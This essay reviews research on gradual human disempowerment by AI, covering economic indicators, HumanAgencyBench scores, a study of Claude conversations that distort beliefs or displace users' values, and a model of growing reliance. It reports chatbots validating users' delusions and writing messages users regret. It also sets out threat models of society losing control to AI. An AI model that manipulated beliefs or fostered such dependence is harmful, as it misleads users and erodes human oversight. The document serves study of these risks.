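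If AI greatly reduced the need for human work, labour's share should eventually fall. Anyone watching for that fall has to follow the same measure over time. The 60 per cent figure comes from an international database that counts part of what self-employed people earn as payment for their work. A narrower measure counts only employee pay and benefits, so it gives a lower figure. Someone who compared an old figure from the database with a new one from the narrower measure could see a fall where there was none.

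Even a real fall in labour's share of income would not by itself show that AI had caused it. The share can also fall because companies gain market power, because unions weaken, or because industries that employ few people grow faster than the rest. AI can also lower the share without replacing any workers, for example if a boom in data centres brings chip makers large profits. Comparing today's share with an earlier year's can't separate these causes. An economist would have to estimate what the share would have been without AI, perhaps by comparing industries that adopted it early with similar ones that did not.

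Consumer spending is an even less reliable sign of control. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, consumers could still account for 70 per cent of GDP after labour's share had fallen to zero. They could choose what to buy but no longer go on strike. If AI assistants chose their purchases for them, these would still count as consumer spending. A rush to build data centres could also lower consumers' share of GDP for a few years without taking any choices from them.

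Wages could also be a misleading measure. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Until the collapse, wages would look encouraging compared with either last year or the distant past.

For better indicators, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the money that AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. The last comes closest to counting the town's decisions, but somebody would have to define a major decision and persuade companies to report honestly who made each one. They also propose using the complexity of legislation to indicate how well people can understand the law. This is a rough guide at best, because legislators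 were writing laws that were hard to understand long before they had AI.

### Scoring chatbots against a good answer

Other researchers have tried to measure how individual AI systems affect their users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape her future through her actions. For each behaviour, they used a language model to write and filter 500 simulated user requests. Another model then marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

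In one test, a student asks for help with a statistics problem but doesn't want to be told the answer directly. One chatbot asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, which earned it all ten points. Another explained the answer and scored zero, because its deductions came to 18 points.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
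| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Refusing to act as a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Scores did not improve steadily as models became more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on refusing inappropriate relationships, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. People also disagree about what supports agency. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to mark some of the answers, the marking model's scores agreed with the people's average scores more than individual people's scores agreed with one another.

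The baseline here is an ideal answer to a single request. A score of 40 per cent shows how far a model falls short of that ideal, but it does not mean the model removed 60 per cent of anyone's agency. Someone who gets a mediocre answer may still be better able to act than she would have been without an assistant. To find out whether this is so, researchers would have to compare people who used the assistant with people who did not, and Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomised trials.

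### Searching real conversations for harm

*Who's in Charge?* examines real use instead. Its four authors, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used privacy-protecting software to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

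The researchers looked for conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgments with the chatbot's, or leading her to act against her own values. Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

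Risk was more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

They also found signs that some of the harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so their approval does not prove that their control is secure.

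In this study, the baseline for a user's beliefs is the facts, and the baseline for her judgments and actions is her own values. The researchers don't ask what she would have believed without Claude. If she arrives already convinced that her neighbours are spying on her and Claude agrees, the conversation counts as dangerous even if she would have believed it anyway. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. For example, the researchers don't consider people disempowered if they can no longer steer by the stars but have satellite navigation.

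### Reliance that grows between conversations

Navigation looks less harmless over a longer period. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them reliable and stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't work out the route herself. Her goals have not changed, and she could have ignored the advice every time.

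Oberman models this with a number ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange,

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

where η is how strongly the exchange builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose she starts with no reliance, η is 0.01 and δ is 0. The first exchange raises ε to 1 per cent, and no later exchange adds as much as that. After a hundred exchanges she follows the advice 63 per cent of the time. Someone comparing each exchange with the one before would see almost nothing happen. (If reliance also faded at a rate of 0.01, it would level off at 50 per cent.)

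Oberman measures the loss against what the person could have achieved alone at the start, by her original standards:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for help

Displacement is how much worse her circumstances have become for someone acting alone. The lost guarantee is the further drop in what she can be sure of achieving whatever the adviser says, and the credit is what she gains because the real adviser is better than the worst possible one. Suppose she could originally have achieved 100 alone. After her circumstances changed, she could achieve only 90 alone, and because she relies on the adviser, she can now guarantee only 60. The adviser is excellent, and with its help she achieves 105. Her loss is the displacement plus the lost guarantee minus the credit, or 10 + 30 − 45 = −5, so she has gained overall. But what she can be sure of achieving without depending on the adviser's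 good behaviour has fallen from 100 to 60.

Oberman proves that a single check at deployment can't usefully limit the loss if reliance can keep growing afterwards. He also points out a weakness in his baseline, which stays fixed at the person's original ability even though real ability declines with disuse. His results cover one person and one adviser, so they don't show what would happen to a whole society.

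### From single conversations to a whole society

People can lose much of their control over society even when the rate of harmful conversations is low. In the town, every conversation with the fifty systems could be accurate, and residents could act on their own values every time. They would still be unable to change course, even with no harmful conversations.

The conversations that look safest may matter most. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of the Claude conversations and was among the topics least often rated dangerous. If companies eventually used this help to employ far fewer programmers, the implicit alignment that comes from needing programmers would weaken, even though nobody's beliefs or values had suffered. The study doesn't show that this has happened, and it wasn't designed to. It also left out people who never talked to Claude, such as a worker whose employer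 consulted it about replacing her.

A rate also omits the direction of the distortions. Chatbots that changed the votes of one person in a thousand could decide a close election if the changes all favoured the same party, whereas changes in random directions would largely cancel out.

The harmful conversations could still contribute to a wider loss of human control. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If such teams tend to produce work that doesn't fit their human members' values, their success would spread that mismatch through the economy and culture. Testing this would require following the work after the conversation ends.

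Most risk frameworks aren't designed for such effects. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for the Australian government on AI agents that deal with one another. It leaves gradual disempowerment outside its scope, along with other harms that no single failure causes. It acknowledges that each handover can look reasonable and stay well controlled while people lose influence overall, and that losses such as the dignity of work barely register when a company assesses its own risks. It is reasonable for a manual on deploying agents to leave this out, but somebody else then has to track the combined effect.

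Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes gradual loss of control. He classes it as unintentional, arising from many agents, and non-linear, meaning small causes can interact to produce a disproportionate result. In his example, capable AI displaces workers, and people end up unable to afford to survive. Because people want capable AI for its benefits, he expects most protection to come later in this chain, from managing AI's spread and making sure people's needs are met.

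### Slow damage and a sudden shock

Gradual harm could also end abruptly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, in which a powerful system causes disaster directly, from accumulative ones. In her account, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights each do moderate damage. Together they wear down a society's resilience until some event sets off a collapse from which it can't recover.

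Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require such an event, because in their account a society could run smoothly while its people lose influence. For Kasirzadeh, the important comparison is between the shocks a society can survive now and those it could survive before.

Suppose a flood takes ten of the town's decisions out of residents' hands for a year. If they held all 100, they would drop to 90 and cope. After the thirty-fifth AI system arrives they hold 65, which looks safe, but the flood leaves them with 55 and they can't change course. An investigator will probably blame the flood, though the residents would have been fine if either the flood or the thirty-five systems had been absent. Removing any one system would have left them with 56, so no single system passes the but-for test. An assessor who wanted to protect the residents against such floods would have to stop at the thirtieth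 arrival.

Chin gives a real example of slow change followed by sudden failure. Over years, traders had handed much of their work to algorithms. On 6 May 2010, one very large sell order set off selling by these algorithms, and American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. Because prices recovered so quickly, the example illustrates the sudden shock much better than the irreversible loss.

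### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main complaint about both accounts is that the people in them hardly react. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes things worse but neglect feedback that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička expects organised conflict between groups that depend on the AI industry and groups that it harms. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sharp social break before the technology arrives.

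Kulveit and colleagues had considered part of this. They describe how societies develop "cultural antibodies" against spam, online propaganda and addictive games, but fear AI will change culture faster than people can adapt. They also expect AI-run police and surveillance to make it easier for governments to prevent protests. History gives their critics only modest support, since Jedlička himself concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He makes a good case that the future could go in several directions, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

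His point matters for the joint baseline because anyone estimating what fifty systems will do to the town has to assume something about how residents will react. If residents protest after the thirtieth system arrives and stop the other twenty, the forecast that the town will lose its ability to change course will be wrong, possibly because residents believed it.

Jedlička also criticises the assumption that AI will spread fairly evenly. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government can control deployment much more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which hold back will fall behind, so that the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence. As with coal, whether a country falls behind depends on how many others hold back. In the meantime, researchers can use the differences between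 countries to compare places that adopted AI at different speeds.

### Can institutions adapt?

A more general objection is that institutions have survived earlier technological change. Machines took over weaving and arithmetic, people moved into other work, and living standards rose. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder thinking to people, whereas AI may eventually do the harder thinking too. They also think past adaptation depended partly on institutions needing people. They argue that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had needed educated workers and invested in them. A government that could rely on AI would have less reason to make that investment.

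This reply is persuasive only if AI becomes a better substitute for most human work. While people remain necessary for many tasks, they keep some leverage, which they can use to build institutions that don't depend on their usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues recommend this and believe people can still intervene. They think limits on AI's role would help for a time, but the more profit a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

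Expert opinion gives some idea of how much deliberate adaptation might achieve. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five, including the centralisation of power. AI use continues in both scenarios, so the difference between them measures the value of the safeguards, not the effect of AI. Five years is also a short period for judging a gradual process.

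### When AI gives people new options

AI can increase people's control as well as reduce it. A resident who could never follow the town's accounts might use a chatbot to find a mistake in the budget, and a few volunteers might draft a bus timetable in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI representatives that could argue for people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. They list the difference between helpful assistance and harmful displacement as an open research question.

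Whether such gains can make up for losses depends on the measure. In a plain count of options, any new option can make up for any lost one. Relative reachability, the measure from the grid worlds, gives no credit for new options, which seems too strict when people have gained something valuable. Oberman's formula gives credit for them, but as the driving example showed, that credit can hide a fall in what the person can guarantee.

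Suppose the town has all fifty systems and the residents hold 50 decisions. A new AI assistant lets them make 12 decisions that were previously too complicated for them, including how to staff the public works department. They now hold 62 and can change course again. If they use the assistant to train staff and take back ten of the old decisions, the gain will last even if they lose the assistant. If they merely come to rely on it, the supplier can return them to 50 by withdrawing it or raising its price.
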